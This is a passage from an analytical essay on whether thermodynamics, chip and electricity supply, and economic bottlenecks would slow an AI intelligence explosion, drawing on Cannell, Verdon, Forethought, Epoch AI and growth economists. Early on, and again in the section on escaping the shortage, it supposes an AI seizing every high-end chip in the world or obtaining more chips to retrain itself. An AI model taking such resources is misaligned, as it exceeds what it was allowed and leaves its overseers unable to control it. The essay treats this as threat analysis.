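The estimate by Ho and colleagues offers a partial check on premise 2. Cannell treats the brain's 10^14 signals a second as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 operations a second on a chip, or 10^15 per joule. On that conversion, the best possible conventional chip would be less than five times as efficient as the brain, and premise 2 would be nearly right. If a signal is worth only one operation, the brain performs 10^13 operations per joule. Chips had already matched that by 2025, and the best possible one would be 470 times as efficient as the brain,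 still well short of Yudkowsky's half a million.

For premise 3, Cannell calculated how quickly an AI could retrain itself if it seized every high-end AI chip in the world. He estimated that there were under a million such chips, which together could perform about 10^26 operations a day. He assumed that each level above human takes ten times as much training as the one before. If human level takes 10^26 operations, the chips could not quite complete the next level in a week. If it takes 10^24, they might complete three levels. The stock of chips has grown since he wrote, so the same calculation would now allow faster progress.

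Cannell calls a fast foom possible but unlikely, and he expects mostly smooth progress towards a singularity in about 2048.

### Reversible computers and other ways round the limit

Several LessWrong users objected that Cannell's limit applies only to the computers people build today. The Landauer limit applies to erasing information. A reversible computer would keep enough information at every step to run backwards, so in principle it could compute while giving off almost no heat. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Reversible designs tend to be slower, larger and more sensitive to noise, and he said that hardly anyone was working on them.

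Takahashi and Hayashi point out that even a reversible machine must use energy to erase memory it wants to reuse. If it is supplied with blank memory, it can fill that memory with information while giving off arbitrarily little heat. Once the memory is full, however, the machine has to erase it before using it again, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. A reversible computer might therefore perform far more than 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, as Forethought also allows, but it could not exceed the limit on bits learned and retained. It would also have to work slowly, because the heat approaches zero only as the steps become infinitely slow.

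Less exotic changes, such as more efficient wiring, might also help. Wiring uses much of a chip's energy, but moving a bit does not erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it. One commenter suggested optical or superconducting connections. Cannell answered that optical components are too bulky to replace the fine wiring inside a chip.

Another suggestion was to make the hardware colder. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is about a quarter of that at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would use the other three-quarters to pump the heat out into a warm room. Colder hardware would therefore save energy only in surroundings that were already cold, such as outer space.

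One critic also challenged the large allowance for reliability. A circuit needs a high energy barrier to hold a bit securely, but no law of physics requires it to waste all that energy when it erases the bit. The critic calculated that multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not use more than about 0.3 electronvolts. Cannell objected that conventional chips do waste the energy and that the calculation leaves out the wires.

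The critic seems right about what physics permits, and Cannell about the chips that exist. Their disagreement is therefore about how soon an AI could invent better hardware and get it made. Cannell's argument is strong over a few days, but over ten or twenty years it depends on nobody finding a practical alternative to conventional chips, even with AI searching for one.

### What energy efficiency leaves out

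AI could be much less energy-efficient than people and still replace them. A data centre can draw megawatts, so AI isn't limited to the power a brain can get from food. Suppose an AI could do a researcher's job but used 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much power as a brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour.

Verdon told Manifold that the smartest people run on 20 watts, while Anthropic's Mythos model probably needs a cluster that draws something like a megawatt. He was unsure of the megawatt figure, and the gap per user is smaller because a large cluster can serve many users at once. He expects AI hardware to close or at least narrow the gap over the next decade.

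Speed may also matter more than energy efficiency in an intelligence explosion. Cannell himself says that brain-like hardware gives up speed to save energy and would take years or decades to learn, so he considers it useless for a foom. AI developers can make the opposite choice and use more energy to get an answer sooner.

One commenter observed that an AI that rewrites its own code could improve by getting more out of each operation, even though the thermodynamic efficiency of its chips would stay the same. On Kording's figures, the price of using a language model falls about fourfold each year. Chips become only about 1.4 times as energy-efficient in that time, so most of the fall must come from something else, probably including better software.

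Cannell addresses software in premise 4. He argues that evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years and kept finding similar solutions, which researchers have now rediscovered. He has acknowledged that this argument is softer and less quantitative than his hardware argument. That is a serious weakness, because a foom through software alone would not require better chips.

Theorists have not agreed on what to measure either. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) lists five recent attempts to connect intelligence with thermodynamics. One uses bits learned per joule, and another uses the watts needed per unit of intelligence. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that their own results depend on the chosen benchmark and are not a universal score for intelligence. Without an agreed measure, no one can convert a limit on bits per joule into a limit on how intelligent a machine can be.

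### How much room is left

Forethought's estimates of the room for growth in each feedback loop rest on three separate calculations.

For software, Forethought starts from the five orders of magnitude between human learning and an AI that takes 10^29 operations to train. It adds another 4 to 10 because it thinks software could learn more efficiently than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and evolution was limited to brains that biology could build. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and the headline figure of 12 is the midpoint.

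This is the most speculative of the estimates. It assumes that one operation on a chip is about as useful as one in the brain, and it depends on the figure of 10^29 operations, which Forethought extrapolated from OpenAI's earlier models. If an AI of the same ability needed only 10^27 operations, the starting gap would be three orders of magnitude and the midpoint would fall to 10.

The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics. Conventional chips have about two orders of magnitude of improvement left, and hardware near the Landauer limit would bring the total to about 6.5, which Forethought reports as 6. Reversible computing might add more.

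In its analysis of chip production, Forethought estimates how much energy AI could eventually use. AI chips consumed an estimated 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could then increase the energy supply by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these increases would multiply AI's energy use by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

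| Sources of improvement | Total room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software alone | About 12 |
| Software and chip technology | About 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | About 23 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | About 32 |

Forethought calls its work a rough research note and is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It deliberately left out human constraints, and accepts that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. The totals therefore show little about how fast AI will improve, but they make it hard to believe that physics puts a ceiling just above human ability. Even if the software estimate were too high by nine orders of magnitude, a thousandfold gain would remain.

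### The gains that Extropic expects

Verdon also has a commercial reason to think computing is far from its limits. He told Manifold, speaking of his company Extropic's hardware, that it is hard to beat the impact of "10,000 times more intelligence per watt".

Most chips use energy to keep random noise from disturbing their calculations. Extropic's Z1 chip runs its transistors at such low power that they behave randomly, and it computes with that randomness. Its basic unit is the "pbit", which takes the value 0 or 1 with a probability that depends on its neighbours. A program can read many pbits and average the results to get ordinary numbers.

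Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes models suited to this hardware that resemble transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The company estimates that the hardware would run them over 100 times more efficiently than a GPU, the kind of chip that most AI uses. Each pbit connects to only 16 others, so the models lack most of the connections in a normal transformer. Other processors handle the steps that the Z1 cannot. Extropic describes the work as a preliminary investigation.

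Larger figures come from easier tasks or from theory. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) credits Extropic with a 10,000-fold gain on simple black-and-white pictures of clothes. It also explains why such results are hard to repeat with larger models. If each of D features must be able to influence every other, the number of wires grows as D², and in modern models D is often 10,000 or more. The paper proposes a way around this and calculates a theoretical gain of about 10,000,000-fold. The Rational Optimist Society, advertising an interview with Verdon, promises gains of up to 100,000,000-fold.

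Extropic has competitors with similar hopes. *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* (Shepherd, 2026) describes an image generator that uses another kind of physical computing.

A gain of 100,000,000-fold would exceed the roughly three-million-fold that Forethought allows for irreversible 8-bit arithmetic. It could still be possible, because a chip that lets a physical process produce random samples can avoid much of the arithmetic. The limit for ordinary calculations is therefore not a general ceiling on AI. If Verdon is right about even the 10,000-fold gain, the same power stations could support far more AI. His claims weaken the suggestion that thermodynamics will soon hold AI back, but they don't make an overnight explosion more likely, since companies would still have to manufacture and install the chips.

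### The premise that thermodynamics supports

Thermodynamics gives good support to the premise that an explosion needs energy, at least for any machine that keeps erasing information. It also supports a narrow version of the premise that intelligence cannot replace the scarce input, because no amount of intelligence makes it possible to erase a bit at room temperature with less than 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Chips use millions of times more than that for each operation, so AI could greatly reduce its need for energy before reaching this limit.

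Whether energy supply can keep up with AI depends on how fast people or machines can build power stations, so the laws of thermodynamics provide no evidence for the other premise, that it cannot. These laws also don't show that growth would stop before it mattered. Cannell's case against a foom within days is better than Verdon's, but its strength comes mostly from how long chip-making and training take. An AI that found better algorithms overnight could run them the next morning on the same chips and power supply.

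## Electricity and chips as limits on growth

A company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns, but it has to wait for more chips and more electricity. Verdon raised this limit in his June 2026 interview with Manifold. He said there are "only so many nuclear reactors we can build to power GPUs", and that progress might therefore follow "a bit of an S-curve" for a while.

An S-curve starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. The simplest version is

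dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K),

where x is the amount of AI computing, r is its early growth rate and K is the level at which growth stops. While x is a small fraction of K, the curve looks almost exactly like unlimited exponential growth. By the time x reaches half of K, the growth rate has fallen by half. Verdon gave no figure for K, and his argument depends on it. K also isn't fixed, since it rises whenever someone builds a power station or gets more computing out of each watt.

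Verdon does not expect the flat part of the curve to last. He said on Manifold that new kinds of hardware would start the next cycle of growth, and admitted he was biased because his own company makes one.

Marc Andreessen had given a broader warning two months earlier, in the April interview *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He said that the entire supply chain for AI computing had sold out or was selling out for the next three or four years. He thinks the shortage already makes AI worse than it could be, because companies would use more computing power for training and get better models if GPUs were ten times cheaper and more plentiful. But he expects high demand to attract heavy investment in new factories, and he thinks growth will speed up again once they open. He also lists self-improvement among the breakthroughs that already work. He treats the shortage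 as a delay and doesn't present it as a reason to think that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

### What a data centre needs

The scarcest parts of an AI data centre are mostly inside the servers. AI chips do the arithmetic, while memory chips store the model and supply it to them. Advanced packaging, a manufacturing step, joins the two kinds of chip closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Andreessen expects AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using other software, to cause shortages of ordinary processors and network equipment as well.

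Demand for chips still exceeds supply, but supply is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of two million Nvidia H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

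Counting arithmetic operations can understate this growth. Epoch AI also measured how much agent work the world's chips could handle, accounting for memory and the connections between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Chips are also the largest cost of an AI data centre. Tim Fist, who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates in Complex Systems' *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* that they make up about 80% of the total cost of ownership, assuming they last five or six years. Their share would be higher if they became obsolete sooner.

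Electricity, the building, cooling and everything else make up the remaining 20% of the total cost, so even a doubling of the electricity price would raise that total by less than a fifth. An AI company would rather pay a high price for power than let expensive chips stand idle. The price of electricity is therefore unlikely to stop the build-out, but a lack of available power still could.

The parts of the supply chain take very different times to expand.

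| What has to expand | Time it takes | A possible way round the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of a new chip design | Weeks to start production, about a year to match the existing stock of chips (Forethought) | Reserve more of the new chips for training leading models |
| Chip factories | Years (Forethought) | Make better chips in existing factories |
| A gigawatt-scale data centre | About two years (Epoch AI) | Spread a training run over several smaller sites |
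| Long-distance power lines in the US | About ten years on average (Complex Systems) | Generate power at the data centre |

### Whether electricity is the binding constraint

Fist's team at the Institute for Progress expected a leading training cluster to need at least a gigawatt by 2027 and about five gigawatts by 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a very large nuclear plant. The 2027 forecast looks about right, since Epoch AI reports that the largest data centres were approaching a gigawatt in November 2026.

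Fist thinks electricity is a serious bottleneck in the United States, largely because the country builds power lines slowly. He says it added about 4,000 miles of lines in 2013 but was adding only about 500 a year by the time of the interview. A long line crosses many jurisdictions, and opponents in each can sue. One line between Iowa and Wisconsin would connect about 160 clean energy projects to the grid. It had passed the strictest form of environmental review, but lawsuits kept delaying it.

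Nuclear power would be a slow remedy. Patrick McKenzie, who hosts the podcast, doubted that new reactors could fill a gap expected within five years if each took 30 years to plan and build. Companies can get some nuclear power sooner from existing plants. Amazon has planned data centres beside one in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft helped to reopen the 800-megawatt plant at Three Mile Island. But Fist thinks too few such plants have power to spare.

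Verdon's claim is therefore plausible for the next several years if it is only about reactors, but weaker if it is about electricity in general, because developers have other sources. Fist favours building a data centre and its power supply together, away from the public grid. This suits AI better than most computing. A training run doesn't need a fast connection to users, so a company can put it wherever energy is available. An agent that works alone for hours can also be far from the person who gave it the task. The site may still need a fibre-optic cable, but Fist says cables are easier to build than power lines.

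Epoch AI (2025) judged that AI's power demands would grow but be "manageable in principle". In 2026 it still expected the growth in computing, power and data to continue through 2030. Fist agrees that engineers could supply the power, but he thinks American law and politics may prevent them from doing it in time.

A power shortage might greatly slow the growth of computing power without stopping it. Epoch AI found in earlier work that chips become about 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year. If each year's new chips have 2.5 times the computing power of the previous year's, they therefore need about 1.8 times as much electricity. If suppliers could connect only the same amount of new power every year, the computing power added each year would grow by 40% instead of 150%, because the new chips would still be more efficient.

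On the same figures, Verdon's curve might start to bend around 2033. Forethought suggested that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about a hundredfold from its level in early 2025, which would take about eight years at growth of 1.8-fold a year. After that, AI's growth would have to come mainly from better chips, better software or more power stations. These are rough extrapolations, and a local shortage could slow some companies much sooner. But if they are roughly right, the world won't run short of electricity until well after many people expect AI to automate AI research.

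### Money and local consent

Investors can stop funding a build-out before any material runs short. Since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. For the computing power sold to grow 150% a year, spending must therefore grow by about two-thirds a year, which would make annual spending on chips about 13 times as high after five years. If spending stayed level, growth in the computing power sold would fall to 49% a year.

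Andreessen recalls an earlier boom in laying fibre. In 1996 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every quarter, or growing 16-fold a year, and telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre for it. By 1998 traffic was growing more slowly, and companies that had built too much went bankrupt. He says it took until about 2015 to fill the fibre they had laid.

He thinks AI is safer because companies such as Microsoft and Google have plenty of cash and every working GPU brings in revenue immediately. As an investor in AI companies, he has an interest in that conclusion. Working GPUs do earn revenue, unlike unused fibre, but that doesn't guarantee that demand will keep up with several more years of growth. A crash would delay new construction, but it would leave the hardware in place, as it did with the fibre, and somebody could buy the existing chips cheaply.

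Local opposition is another obstacle to data centres. Opponents often worry about utility bills, water use and air pollution. In November 2026, some US voters decided local ballot measures on data centres.

These votes affect particular places, and a developer who loses in one town can try another. They would matter much more if whole states or countries followed. Generating power on site may reassure people who fear higher bills, but a gas plant next to the servers would give them more reason to worry about air pollution. Better AI might design a cleaner and quieter data centre, but residents could still vote against it.

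### How many minds a gigawatt could run

The energy argument often treats a supply of electricity as if it corresponded to a fixed amount of thinking. The human brain shows why it doesn't. At the brain's 20 watts, a gigawatt would power

1,000,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50 million

machines that were as capable and as energy-efficient as a brain. If each machine needed a kilowatt instead, the same gigawatt would run one million. Even one million AI researchers would far outnumber the research staff of all the leading AI companies, and they could work day and night.

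The kilowatt figure is only an illustration. Fist mentions a cluster in Memphis that used about 400 megawatts for 200,000 GPUs, or two kilowatts per GPU, including the surrounding equipment. Nobody knows how many GPUs an AI researcher as good as a human would need, and one GPU can often serve several copies of a model at once. If each researcher needed a megawatt, a gigawatt would run only a thousand. The number of reactors is therefore a poor guide to how much AI research they could support, unless someone also estimates how much power each AI researcher would use.

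Prices provide the best evidence on how quickly that might change. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

The fall is much steeper in some cases. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well for about 0.04 cents a question, roughly 750 times less.

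Other estimates also show prices falling, but the rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another.

A lower price does not always mean lower electricity use. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall in prices to better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces. Competition can reduce prices without saving energy, and Andreessen says the big AI companies currently subsidise their users heavily. If better chips let a dollar buy 1.49 times as much computing each year, software and pricing would account for the remaining fall of roughly ninefold a year.

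Suppose, cautiously, that each year better software cuts the computing needed to run an AI by only a factor of three and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient. A gigawatt that runs one million AIs today would then run 4.2 million next year and nearly 18 million the year after. It would reach 50 million in less than three years, compared with more than eleven years if only the chips improved. Most of the gain comes from software, which can improve without new reactors or chip factories.

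These falling costs apply to abilities that AI already has, while new abilities have been getting more expensive. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Someone who expects electricity to limit AI can fairly object that an explosion needs new abilities as well as cheaper copies of old ones. This objection is strongest before AI can do the work of AI researchers. Once it can, each fall in cost lets a company run more of these AI systems on the same power supply and use them to develop new abilities.

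### Whether self-improving AI would escape the shortage

People who worry about AI also disagree about how long a shortage of computing power would hold it back. In May 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, discussed the question with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. Both accepted that computing power is a constraint for now, but they disagreed about whether an AI that could improve itself would escape it.

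Good evidence suggests that AI could at least loosen the constraint. Costs have fallen very quickly even while people still directed most of the research. Andreessen says a three-year-old Nvidia chip now earns more than it did when new, because software has improved faster than the chip has aged. A general shortage would also raise the value of old chips, so better software may not be the whole explanation. But if he is even partly right, software is already substituting for new hardware.

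Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that engineers can still combine many twofold efficiency improvements into a hundredfold gain by designing the model, its low-level code and the chip together. A hundredfold gain takes between six and seven doublings. An AI could start on the model and the code immediately, but it would have to wait for a factory to make the new chip.

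In Patel's example, the Chinese company DeepSeek designed its model for one generation of Nvidia chips, but the model runs poorly on Google's chips. An AI that could not choose its hardware might therefore gain less than one that could.

Finding savings may not provide an escape, because researchers may need a great deal of computing power to test their ideas. If every GPU brings in revenue, as Andreessen says, a company has to turn customers away whenever it reserves one for research. A company that expected an explosion might accept the lost revenue, but its investors might not.

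An AI could also try to obtain more chips, and the number within reach has grown. Cannell's argument against a sudden takeoff assumed that all the high-end AI chips in the world could perform about 10^26 operations a day. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which is slightly more than Cannell's figure for the whole world. Meta plans a data centre with the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The words "for now" are therefore an important part of what Soares and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree on, since a chip shortage that makes self-improvement impossible one year may not do so the next.

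### How long the hardware loops take

If better software were not enough, the chip design and chip production loops could still drive an explosion, though a slower one.

A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but a few early chips add little to the world's computing power. Forethought estimates that producing as many chips as already exist would take about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling about every 12 months. The wait could be shorter for a company that used most of the new chips to train its best model.

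Forethought suggests that a developer in a hurry would start with software, then move to chip designs that existing factories can make, and only later build new factories.

Forethought discusses one estimate of how fast the slowest loop could eventually run. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate how long an economy would take to build a copy of itself if robots provided the labour for free. The result was about a year, even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation.

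The computing power of new AI chips already grows faster than that, because chip companies are still a small part of the economy and can draw materials, power and money away from other industries. Once they have taken as much as they can, the number of chips can grow only as fast as the industries that supply them. More capable chips and better software could still raise AI's total output faster.

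Forethought thinks the slower feedback loops are more likely to keep accelerating. It puts the chance at about 65% for chip design alone and 80% for chip production alone, compared with about 50% for software. These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the true chances are lower. An explosion that depended on new factories could not happen in a weekend, and people would probably have years of warning. But an economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

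## How economists model a scarce input

A shortage of chips or electricity matters less when people can use something else instead. To explain wages and prices, economists have long measured how easily one input can replace another, and several have applied the same mathematics to AI. Their models include the obstacles that accelerationists point to, yet some still produce explosive growth. The outcome depends on how tightly the scarce input limits production and how long it stays scarce.

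### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that rapid progress in some industries makes the slow ones more important. The usual example is a string quartet, which still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories now need far fewer hours of work to make the same goods. Musicians' pay has to roughly keep up with factory wages, or too few people would become musicians, so concerts grow more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

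Suppose 50 of 100 workers make goods and 50 teach, and people always want goods and lessons in equal amounts. A new machine then makes the goods workers ten times as productive. Only nine of them are still needed, so 91 people can teach, and the output of both goods and lessons rises by about 80%. A second tenfold improvement frees eight more workers and raises output by 9%. After that, no improvement in making goods could raise output by more than another 1%, because almost everyone is already teaching.

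Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that AI could run into the same problem, since growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Agriculture illustrates the pattern, as its share of the economy fell towards zero while it became enormously productive.

The economist Michael Kremer named a related idea, the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It describes production processes in which one weak part can ruin the whole. Charles Jones, one of the three economists who wrote about Baumol and AI, calls such parts "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what is worth calculating.

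Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's essay, adds that average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without changing that rate for long. This is good evidence that a revolutionary technology need not speed up growth, but weaker evidence about AI that can do research, because none of those inventions could take over most of the work of inventing.

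### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. A pizzeria that needs exactly one oven for every three cooks has an elasticity of zero.

Economists usually assume that σ stays the same however much of each input there is. Let C be cognitive labour, which is the thinking that people and AI contribute, and let X be everything else, such as chips, land and laboratory equipment. If both have equal weight, output is

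Y = (½C^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Start with C = X = 1, so that output is also 1. Now let AI increase C without limit while X stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/(2C) + 1/(2X)).

As C grows, 1/(2C) shrinks to nothing and Y approaches 2. Unlimited thinking has only doubled output.

If σ is 0.9, then ρ is −1/9. The term with C again shrinks to nothing, but what remains is (½)^(−9), which is 2⁹, or 512. For any elasticity between 0 and 1, output can rise by a factor of at most

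2^(σ/(1−σ)).

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = √(CX), which has no upper limit. Above 1, enough cognitive labour could keep production going even if X ran out.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the cognitive labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 8 |
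| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

X is a bottleneck in every row except the last, so a bottleneck is compatible with a gain of either a third or 512-fold. If research followed this formula, a tenfold speedup would be impossible at an elasticity of 0.5, but at 0.9 it would require about 220 times as much cognitive labour.

The table also shows why early experience is a poor guide to later growth. With ten times the cognitive labour, an economy with an elasticity of 0.75 produces almost as much as one with an elasticity of 1, although only the first has a ceiling and it is already nearly a third of the way there. Output can also approach a high ceiling slowly. At an elasticity of 0.9, a million times as much cognitive labour brings output to less than a fifth of the maximum.

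Nobody knows which row describes AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58 with one method and about zero with another.

The weights matter too. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some fixed set of tasks in unlimited quantity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's income, output rises by a factor of

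(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a third of national income. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

### Estimating the elasticity

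Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They cite studies of how firms trade off capital against labour, most of which give estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that computing power has become vastly cheaper. If it could easily replace other inputs, firms should have bought so much of it that its share of income rose. The share did rise from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3%.

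The Yale economist William Nordhaus read similar evidence differently. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he concluded that the elasticity between capital and labour was close to 1 and could not reliably be distinguished from it. For information technology and other inputs, he found signs of an elasticity above 1, although recent figures for equipment suggested the opposite. In the formula, an elasticity of 0.3 limits the gain to a third, while an elasticity of 1 puts no limit on it.

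Two studies from 2026 examine this problem in software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Somebody has to check new code before it goes into a product, so human review was a likely bottleneck. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Review evidently did not keep the firm at its old pace, though counting reversals would miss flaws that nobody noticed.

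Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads also lagged behind coding activity. Most of the extra code therefore never became part of a release, as proponents of the weak-link view would expect.

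These numbers are not enough to determine the elasticity, because the result depends on how much of the work behind a release is coding. If coding is half of the work and nothing else changed, an elasticity of 0.3 matches the data almost exactly, and releases could never rise by more than about 35%, however much code AI wrote. If coding is only a quarter of the work, with design, testing and marketing making up the rest, an elasticity of 1 fits just as well, because 2.8 to the power of one quarter is about 1.29. In that case there is no ceiling on releases. The 180% was also the top of a range, so neither calculation is a proper estimate. The study is good evidence that something other than coding slows releases down, but it doesn't show how far they could eventually rise.

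### What the growth models predict

Aghion and colleagues model the economy as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, automating a fixed set of research tasks usually gives a one-time boost. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can settle at a steady rate. In one simulation, workers still earn about two-thirds of national income even as the share of tasks left to them falls towards zero, because those tasks are essential and expensive.

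By contrast, once machines can do every step of research, the equations can lead to infinite income at a finite date. With an elasticity of 1, this can happen while people still do some of the work. In one example, machines need to handle only a little more than half of the tasks. The economists who warn that bottlenecks may prevent explosive growth have also worked out when bottlenecks would not prevent it.

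Nordhaus used a model with information capital, such as computers and software, and a slow-growing input that he treats as labour. Growth keeps accelerating only if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. He calls people who predict this acceleration "accelerationists", whether or not they want it. When he set the elasticity at 1.25, held labour fixed and made information capital 10% more productive each year, growth rose sharply only after about 70 years.

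He proposed six tests of whether such a takeoff was under way. Two were weakly positive, since capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising. But productivity growth was not accelerating, and the other tests were negative or ambiguous. Extending the two rising trends, he estimated that growth would not reach 20% a year for at least a century. His data ended around 2015, before AI could write useful software, so his results are better evidence of what computers had done by then than of what AI will do.

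Jones and Tonetti's simulations start from the history of automation since 1950. In their model, machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than people. This automation leads to new ideas, which improve the machines and cause more automation. If machines improve at the pace typical of American private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth stayed at its present rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

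Both simulations use an elasticity of 0.3, so even severe weak links don't necessarily prevent an explosion, but they do delay it until machines can do nearly everything. In the slower simulation, the first 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them. Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence that growth will never accelerate.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts the growth rate in the faster case at 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% on the grounds that automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to assume.

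These forecasts are mostly about income, and AI could improve very quickly before income does. Aghion and colleagues describe an AI that improves its own thinking without limit while physical work remains essential, so the intelligence explosion happens but its effect on the economy may be modest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the narrow skills that AI needs to find better algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output. Progress in the narrow skills could accelerate without similar progress in the broad ones. A forecast of 2.5% growth therefore does not imply that AI research will be slow.

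### Bottlenecks can move

The doubling at an elasticity of 0.5 depends on X staying fixed, which it doesn't have to when X is human labour. Suppose that people do every task and machines then take over half of the tasks at no cost. The displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, which then have twice as many people. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises fourfold instead of twofold. Displaced programmers can't add to the supply of chips, but a company can move chips from serving customers to research.

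The past also suggests that growth comes largely from removing weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss would still have been 57%. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when machines took them over, which is weak evidence for a history of automation. On ChatGPT's figures, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, though it is still about 2 points for computers and retail.

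With a low elasticity, the last few tasks that AI takes over can also raise output more than all the earlier ones together. At an elasticity of 0.5, their formula gives a tenfold increase in output when AI takes over tasks that earn 90% of income, and a hundredfold increase at 99%. Years of disappointing growth would therefore be consistent with a sudden rise later, provided that AI can eventually do the last tasks.

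Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out several ways AI might speed up that process. New ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model also does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. And it has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. These are fair criticisms of a forecast about AI, though Coey admits that suggesting extra features is much easier than building a model with them.

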